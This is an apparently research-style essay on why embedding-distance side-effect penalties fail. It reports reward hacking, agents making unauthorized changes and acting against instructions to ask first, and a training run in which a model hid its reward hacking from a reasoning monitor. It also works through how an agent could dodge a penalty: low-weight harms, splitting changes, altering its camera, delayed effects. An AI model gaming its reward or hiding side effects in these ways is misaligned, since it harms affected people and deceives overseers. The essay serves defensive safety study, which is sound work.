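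*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results in three harder games. Agents received an additional reward based on the similarity between their recent behaviour and a written instruction. In all three games, they scored lower than agents that received only the game's own reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first goal is to fetch a key, agents received similarity rewards for falling off cliffs.

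This happened because high similarity often did not mean success. Scores stayed high when Huang and colleagues negated the instruction, swapped the order of two tasks or removed one of them. An agent told to switch off a machine and then repair it could therefore earn a high reward for repairing it first, which is dangerous. They also compared two artificial rewards, one that sometimes gave nothing for a completed step and one that sometimes gave a small reward when no step had been completed. The second did more damage to learning. An agent repeats whatever earns a reward, so a mistaken reward can shape its behaviour in a way that a missing one cannot.

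The fix gives a reward only once, and only when the similarity exceeds a high threshold. It also reduces the reward for instructions that seem to be fulfilled suspiciously often. It raised average scores by 67% for one reward model and 22% for another, though the full version did worse in one of the three games. The equivalent for a penalty would be to count a distance as evidence of safety only when it is very small, which would cause more false alarms.

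### When the reward rises and the task fails

Many newer systems show a vision-language model a video of the robot and ask whether the robot has succeeded, instead of comparing embeddings. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm this way to fit a nut onto a peg. The model reported success more often as training went on, but the arm never completed the task. The model often reported success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut. Automatically rewriting the question using a few demonstrations reduced these errors and led to better policies. Replacing an embedding distance with a model that evaluates the whole scene therefore doesn't by itself prevent a policy from exploiting errors in its reward.

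Training can also raise a robot's success rate while making a particular failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from eight video frames. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the team instead rewarded the robot for actually completing the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a real robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts.

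This reward model would have passed the usual checks. Its AUROC was 0.850 for separating successes from all failures, but only 0.539 for separating them from wrong-drawer failures. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about one in six of the initial failures, and most of the others were attempts in which little happened, which are easy to score. The overall AUROC was therefore high again, even though the model did poorly on the cases that training would exploit. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, had reported the same weakness in an earlier reward model, which often gave its top score when a robot handled the wrong object.

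Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. When training rewards high scores but also penalizes departures from the initial policy π₀, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\,r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where τ is one whole attempt, r its reward and β the strength of the penalty for departing. Each kind of attempt becomes more or less common according to how its reward compares with those of the attempts it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer scored far above doing almost nothing, so it became more common even though it didn't score above success. This can be checked before training. On a task with coloured cubes, the team predicted which of three layouts would cause trouble, and training raised wrong-cube stacking from 20% to 69% in that layout and in neither of the others.

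Their repair is relevant to side effects. They redraw the video of each attempt with every object the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, then score the attempt again. A robot that opened the wrong drawer now appears to have done nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 1.9 points. The method requires software that can redraw the scene, and it removes the reward for disturbing other objects without penalizing it.

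### How much of a measured reduction is real

Selection makes measurements misleading even when the errors are random and nobody exploits them on purpose. Suppose an agent compares many plans, and the measured impact M of each is its true impact T plus an independent error U that averages zero. A plan with an unusually low M probably has a lower T than most, but it probably also has an error that happened to be negative. If T and U are both normally distributed, the average true impact of plans measured at m is

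$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid M = m] = \mu + \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T) + \text{Var}(U)}\,(m - \mu)$$

where μ is the average impact of all the plans. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a version of this formula for learned rewards.

When true impact and measurement error have equal variances, each accounts on average for half of any departure from the mean, so half of the apparent reduction in impact is real. If the average plan has an impact of 10 and the agent chooses one measured at 4, the apparent reduction is 6, but the real reduction averages 3. The real share would be 80% if the variance of the error were a quarter of the variance in true impact, and 20% if it were four times the variance in true impact.

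The fraction doesn't depend on how many plans the agent compares, but the gap between the measured and true reductions in impact grows with the number of plans. If T and U each have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest measurement among 100 plans is about 3.5 below the average, and 1.8 of that is a real reduction in impact. Among 1,000 plans, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so comparing more plans still reduces the true impact.

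Rejecting plans above a fixed limit has a similar effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a single proposed change whose harm equals one standard deviation of the measurement error. A rule that accepts the change only if it appears to help will usually reject it, but when the rule does accept it, the measurement is too favourable by 1.53 standard deviations on average.

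The share of a predicted cost difference that is real can also shrink during a search. Tian and colleagues compared 50 candidate plans from the same round on Wall. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. One likely reason is that the surviving plans had become similar in true quality, so errors accounted for more of the remaining differences in predicted cost. With the round-trip check, the share at round 20 was 80%.

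A designer who knows the two variances can correct the estimate by shrinking each measurement towards the average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this doesn't necessarily lead to better choices, because shrinking adds no information to the measurement. If all plans have the same error variance, their order stays the same. The order changes only when the designer knows that some kinds of plan are harder to measure than others.

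The figure of one half also depends on the shape of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines a goal that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with exponentially distributed errors, which are large more often than normally distributed ones. Applied to impact, such errors make some plans look much safer than they are. If true impact and the errors have equal variance, choosing plans with lower measured impact reduces average true impact from 0.5 to about 0.26. Choosing plans with even lower measurements doesn't reduce it further, because those measurements reflect only larger errors.

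It is also doubtful that the encoder's errors are independent of what the designer cares about. An encoder that misses an altered dose will miss it every time, and the harm may be greatest where the error is greatest. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and classifies the possible outcomes as selection becomes extreme. In the worst case, what the designer cares about falls to its lowest possible value while the measure keeps improving.

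Under the normal formula, a better measurement always implies a better true result on average, so selection among random errors can't explain why success on Wall fell. Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion about language models. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. The large model's score R first rose and then fell, following

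$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when they chose the best of n answers. Here d grows with n and measures how far the selection departs from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β and then declines. Larger reward models trained on more data gave better results after optimization, which supports the optimists, but the decline shows that their errors were not all of the harmless, independent kind. A designer who tested a measure on ordinary plans would have estimated the size of its errors there, and a strong search can leave that range.

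## Whether an agent could hide side effects under a distance penalty

An agent under a distance penalty could cause serious harm while receiving almost no penalty if three conditions hold. The encoder must give little weight to a change that matters to people, the change must bring the agent more reward or save it effort, and the agent's planning or training must compare enough courses of action to find one that causes the change.

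The agent doesn't have to intend harm, because a planner that ranks plans by reward minus penalty will rank a harmful plan first if its total is highest, whether or not anything in the agent represents the harm. Agents already cause side effects this way. The office requests in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were all harmless, but in 4.1% of successful runs on unambiguous requests, the agent also made an unauthorized change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer.

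*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments from 2017. Several have a safety score that the agent can't see. In one, a supervisor who is only sometimes present penalizes the agent for taking a shortcut through a hazard. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not hiding it. An agent that did want to hide something could exploit the same weaknesses in a penalty, and would probably find them faster than one that didn't.

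### A vase and a record

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a hospital ward, and that doing so moves the embedding of the ward by 1.0. The careful route earns a reward of 9. Two quicker routes each earn 10, but one breaks a vase, and the other runs over a power cable and erases the only copy of a patient's record. The encoder gives the broken vase a weight of 0.8 and the erased record a weight of 0.02, meaning that each change moves the embedding by that amount in a direction of its own, at right angles to the task's. With Euclidean distance, a side effect of weight w brings the total distance to

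$$d = \sqrt{1.0^2 + w^2}$$

The table shows what each plan earns when λ, the penalty per unit of distance, is 5.

| Plan | Reward | Distance | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful route | 9 | 1.0000 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Break the vase | 10 | 1.2806 | 6.40 | 3.60 |
| Erase the record | 10 | 1.0002 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The agent erases the record. The penalty protects the vase, but it can lead to a worse result than having no penalty. If breaking the vase earned 10.5, an agent without a penalty would break it. With the penalty, the total for breaking the vase would be 4.10, so the agent would erase the record instead.

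No value of λ makes the agent take the careful route. Erasing the record adds only 0.0002 to the distance, so λ would have to exceed about 5,000 for the careful route to score higher than erasing the record. But the task itself incurs a penalty of λ, so once λ exceeds 9, the careful route scores lower than doing nothing. The agent would therefore erase the record until λ is almost 10, and do nothing above that.

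The figure of 5,000 is so high partly because the task's own change masks the side effect. Erasing the record would produce a distance of 0.02 by itself, but a hundredth of that on top of the task. More generally, let R be the reward for the careful plan, g the extra reward for the shortcut and D the distance the task requires. The agent does the task carefully only if λ is below R/D, so a penalty can deter the side effect only if

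$$\sqrt{D^2 + w^2} - D > \frac{gD}{R}$$

With the numbers above, w must be greater than 0.48. The vase's w is well above that, while the record's is too small by a factor of 24. Even if the shortcut gained only 0.01, w would have to exceed 0.047.

Summing the absolute changes along each direction, instead of using Euclidean distance, would lower the required λ from 5,000 to 50, which is still far above 9. Changing the baseline helps more. If the designer could specify the state that a careful delivery would produce and measure distance from there, the careful route would incur no penalty and any λ above 50 would protect the record. But leaving a chair 0.3 away from its expected position would then incur a penalty of at least 15, and the agent would refuse any job whose harmless effects the designer hadn't predicted closely.

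The weights are invented, and real encoders don't give every change a separate direction. But Frias found a similar pattern when auditing a deployed system, where reversing an instruction about a study drug moved the embedding less than some faithful rewrites did.

### Plans that a penalty fails to count

In the example, the penalty blocks one shortcut and the agent takes another that causes damage elsewhere. Arbital's page on low impact calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". When a penalty rules out the best plan, the new best plan may be a similar one that falls into a gap in the definition of impact. The page adds that the more a perfect measure would restrict the agent, the more the agent gains by finding such gaps. A more capable agent also has more plans to choose from, including some its designers never tested, so a penalty that worked in early trials could fail later.

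A learned distance can miss a change because it gives the affected feature a low weight or, if it compares camera images, because the camera doesn't show the change. *Worrying about the Vase*, by Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout), describes an agent that starts a harmful process, looks away until it has finished, and then looks back and takes the result for a new object. The essay also notes that passing strong magnets over a hard drive would destroy its contents without changing how the drive looks, and that it is unclear how to represent this loss even in a learned embedding.

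A penalty that compares only present states misses delayed effects. If a robot cracks a water pipe behind a wall, the room looks the same until damp shows through. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing simulated futures, but this detects the damp only if the world model predicts it, and a search over plans tends to favour those whose results the model gets wrong.

An agent can also divide some large changes into small ones. It can empty a database a few rows at a time, though it can't break a vase gradually. Many systems ignore small differences so that sensor noise doesn't count as change, and TurnTrout warns that a side effect spread over a long time could pass for noise. Even without a threshold, smaller steps reduce the total penalty if it adds up the cosine distances between successive states without taking square roots. Turning the embedding by 90 degrees adds 1 to the penalty in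 a single step but only 0.12 in ten equal steps. Taking the square root of each distance removes this advantage, and so does comparing every state with a fixed baseline.

An agent can make the measured distance small by altering the observation without reducing the harm. If the penalty depends on the robot's own camera, pointing the camera back at a tidy corner may be enough. Çağatan and Zhao tested a simple version of this problem in Tomato Watering, where the agent earns reward for tomatoes that appear watered and one square on the board makes them all appear so. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 13.26 on this visible reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score for tomatoes it had actually watered. One of the four models showed no gap, scoring 5.01 on both. The prompts didn't explain the objective, so some of this behaviour may reflect confusion about the task. But when Çağatan and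 Zhao trained smaller models by reinforcement learning in other gridworlds, optimizing the visible reward widened the gap between visible and hidden scores.

An inaction baseline can also hide side effects when there are two agents. Arbital's page describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each can calculate that the world would look almost the same if it did nothing, because the other would do the work. Both therefore measure almost no impact, however large their joint effect, and a better encoder would not fix this.

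### Reasons an agent might not find them

A robot can't set pixels one by one, so it can't produce most adversarial perturbations and metamers. This is a good reason to expect fewer strange failures from robots than the attack results suggest. However, it doesn't rule out the erased record, because a ward with a missing record is still in an ordinary state. The limit is also weaker for software agents, which can choose every character of the documents they write.

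Operators could also keep the encoder secret. That would prevent the agent from calculating which changes the encoder ignores, but an agent that trains on the penalized reward learns something about the encoder from every attempt. In the example, the totals for the two shortcuts differ by 1.40. Even if each attempt's total varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1, twenty attempts at each would almost always show which earns more. Secrecy is impossible when the agent plans with a latent world model, because that model predicts the encoder's embeddings. Secrecy works best if operators use the distance only to check finished plans and never give the agent the result.

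Serious harm also tends to cause other changes. TurnTrout gives the example of pollution, which a penalty may not register directly but which usually leads to changes it does register. An erased record might lead staff to repeat tests and search filing cabinets. Armstrong and Levinstein relied on a similar idea when they proposed tracking billions of variables. This is probably the best of the three replies, because the greatest harms affect the most things.

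But the traces have to appear early enough for the penalty to deter the agent. Suppose the erased record eventually causes a disturbance as visible as the broken vase, and the agent is penalized once, when the disturbance appears. At λ = 5, the penalty is 1.40, more than the shortcut's gain of 1. An agent that discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.97 per step, as in the SafeLife experiments, would value this penalty at less than 1 if the disturbance appeared more than 11 steps later. If it appeared after the episode ended, the penalty would be zero.

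### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent with a penalty on the distance between learned embeddings and then checked for side effects that the distance did not register. Separate studies have shown that encoders miss consequential changes and that agents exploit errors in embedding distances when pursuing a goal. Agents would probably exploit such errors under a distance penalty too, but nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen or how much harm it would do.

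TurnTrout came close to such a test in 2018 with a proposal called latent space whitelisting. Designers would show the agent examples of acceptable changes and record where each one starts and ends in the embedding space. Any other change would incur a penalty proportional to its distance from the nearest acceptable one. The task's own changes can go on the list and incur no penalty, so they don't mask side effects as they do under a plain distance penalty. But a harmful change would also go almost unpenalized if the encoder placed it close to an acceptable one.

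The experiment tested a simpler version that used object classes instead of embeddings. In 100 random grid worlds, an agent with a whitelist finished every level without a side effect at reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. The simulation gave the agent a noisy class label for each object, so a broken vase always registered as a large change. The test therefore couldn't show what happens when a representation barely registers the damage. Wainwright and Eckersley's test in SafeLife couldn't show this either, because its penalty counted every changed cell.

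An accident at Google provides an analogy from language models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, silent hacks roughly quadrupled and openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth.

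In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in such talk in the other run. The penalized sign of bad behaviour became rarer while the behaviour itself apparently became more common, which is the risk illustrated by the example of the vase and the record. These figures do not show that the model intended to conceal anything.

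The analogy is limited because a model can easily leave a word out of its reasoning, whereas an agent can keep an embedding distance small only by arranging the world or its camera to do so. Hiding the sign of a side effect is therefore often harder than it was in Google's run.

### Comparing readable state exactly

When the state of the world consists of database entries or files, a designer can list every change and doesn't need an encoder. Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, used this approach to train agents that work with software tools. For each task, they first run a sequence of tool calls that completes it and record the difference between the starting and final states. This difference is the target. An agent can take another route, but its reward depends on how closely its own changes match the target:

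$$R_{\text{goal}} = \frac{\text{required changes made correctly}}{\text{all required changes} + U}$$

U is the penalty for unexpected changes. Changing one field adds 1 to U, and deleting a record adds the number of fields it contained. The reward is 1 only if the agent made every required change and left no other changes.

Suppose a task requires four changes to a patient's contact details. An agent that makes all four and also changes the dose from 10 mg to 70 mg scores 4/5, or 0.8. The comparison always registers the new dose, however little the edit changes a text encoder's output. But the score doesn't measure harm. An agent that made the four required changes and left the dose alone, but deleted an old visitor entry with 12 fields, would score only 4/16, or 0.25.

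An agent might also accept the penalty to finish the task. If it could make the fourth change only by altering the dose, it would earn 0.8 for doing so and 0.75 for stopping after three. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, has a stricter rule that reduces the score for the whole task to zero if there is any unexpected change. As a training reward, that rule would remove the incentive to alter the dose, but it would also give nothing to an agent that completed the task but left one stray comment.

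Fei and colleagues generated 1,697 tasks averaging 69 tool calls. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, training on worked examples raised a small model's success rate from 84.4% to 85.3%. Reinforcement learning with the state-change reward, which penalizes unexpected changes, then raised it to 91.2%, so the penalty is compatible with good performance. But these scores measure task success, not how much the penalty reduced harmful side effects.

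The method also requires the correct result to be specified in advance, which is possible for a generated training task but seldom for a new user request. The comparison covers only what the database records, and someone must choose which differences to ignore, such as automatically generated values. Fei and colleagues caution that a matching state doesn't establish that an action was authorized or safe in a real application. They leave to future work tasks with several acceptable results and limits on what an agent does along the way.

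*Task Success Is Not Enough* deals with the last of these by checking every change an agent makes, not only the final state. Each task has a list of permitted changes, so an agent asked to move one meeting isn't permitted to cancel the whole series. This catches an email sent to the wrong person, which no later action can undo. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects visible outside the user's workspace. When a request was ambiguous, for instance because two emails fitted the user's description, the agent wasn't permitted to change anything until it had asked. The models acted anyway in 38.8% of those runs, although their instructions told them to ask.

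A person can also review an exact list of changes before they become permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) introduces a file system that holds an agent's changes for review and lets the agent return to an earlier snapshot. In its 11 tasks, a routine command did hidden damage, such as deleting source files or overwriting settings. Without the file system, no agent reliably prevented the damage. With it, a Claude agent that had run a formatting command saw that two source files had changed and two documents had disappeared, so it restored the snapshot. In another case, an agent accepted changes to two settings files because it judged them to be expected fixes. The system still held these changes for the user, who would have had to notice the damage the agent missed.

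### Penalizing checkable actions

A designer who can't compare states can still penalize particular actions. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) argue that software can detect many bad actions easily and reliably even when it can't judge whether the agent is making progress. Their method checks each action against fixed rules, such as a requirement to read a file before changing it. It penalizes violations immediately, gives small credit for meeting obligations, and keeps the ordinary reward for completing the task.

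On simulated administration and customer service tasks, agents trained only on outcomes broke such rules in nearly every episode. Adding the penalties and credits brought violations close to zero while keeping task success high. Li and Shi also tested the method on TerminalBench, where agents run real shell commands and a rule can flag destructive ones. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, and the agents ran about three times as many productive commands as those trained only on outcomes. But both kinds of agent completed only about one task in ten, so the result is weak evidence of whether a more capable agent would find ways around the rules.

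The penalty worked only when combined with a task reward. When Li and Shi trained agents on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. They call this the inaction trap. A large λ has the same effect in the ward example.

The rules apply to actions rather than to measured change, so no encoder can cause a miss. But someone has to think of each rule, and the rule has to match the action. A check for destructive commands would stop an agent from erasing a whole directory, but it would probably allow a routine formatting command like the one above, whose damage came from the script it ran. Rules on actions and exact comparison of files therefore catch different side effects.

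### Giving known variables more weight

If the designer knows that records matter, they can try to fix this by raising the weight of records in the distance. In the example, raising the erased record's weight from 0.02 to 0.7 lowers that plan's total to 3.90, just below the careful route's 4.00, with λ unchanged. This is possible only if the representation contains something that corresponds to the record. If the encoder mixes the record with other features, multiplying its weight by 35 would also magnify many harmless changes.

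Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, discuss this problem for planners that describe the world with explicit variables. A model learned from images may have no variable for a particular side effect, so nobody can directly tell the planner to avoid it. But a model with many variables may include effects the user never thought of, and a planner can then try to change as few variables as possible.

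Klassen and colleagues give the example of a robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. The oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The planner can score better by cleaning up some of it, because the researchers had added variables for oil on the ground to the model by hand. Counting changed variables doesn't distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones, so they also discuss planners that minimize the number of goals that become unreachable for others. Unlike attainable utility preservation, this protects the beaver's options and not just the truck's.

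*Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Its agents practised skills before receiving a task, and were penalised for changing any variables other than the few each skill was supposed to change. They could reach three times as many states as with ordinary skills, and in later tasks they avoided side effects that the goal didn't mention. But the method starts from a state that is already divided into variables, such as the positions of separate objects, and an embedding of a camera image isn't divided this way.

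A designer could supplement a learned distance by directly penalizing changes to known variables, such as medication records. This would protect those variables, but the encoder's errors would remain for all other changes.

### Measuring outcomes and holding back a metric

Operators can also measure the outcome they care about. Software can try to open the patient's record after the robot has finished, and a pharmacist can compare the dose given with the prescription. Reading the hard drive would reveal the damage from TurnTrout's magnets. Çağatan and Zhao could detect the gap in Tomato Watering because the environment counted the tomatoes the agent actually watered.

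Such a check has to use information that the agent can't alter, and it often comes too late to prevent the harm. It can still prevent the harm from happening again, or lower the agent's reward during training so that the agent no longer benefits from the harmful shortcut. These checks are practical for a few known dangers, but a hospital can't test every object on a ward after each delivery.

Designers can detect more side effects with a held-out metric, a second encoder that they keep out of the agent's reward and planning and use only to inspect the results. Suppose this encoder gives the erased record a weight of 0.5. It would then measure a distance of 1.12 for the shortcut and 1.00 for the careful route, while the penalty's encoder measures nearly the same distance for both. That disagreement would give operators a reason to look more closely. The second encoder should have a different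 design, so that it shares fewer of the first one's errors. A model that reads both versions of the records together would be better still.

Google's accident shows the value of a measure that training doesn't target. The words in the model's reasoning suggested that hacking had declined, but separately measured features of its solutions suggested the opposite.

A held-out metric loses its value if designers keep acting on its results. Suppose the metric misses 10% of hidden side effects, and the designers retrain the agent whenever the metric detects one, until the agent passes. If every retrained agent has a new hidden side effect, the chance that the metric misses one within ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The designers would then deploy that agent because it passed.
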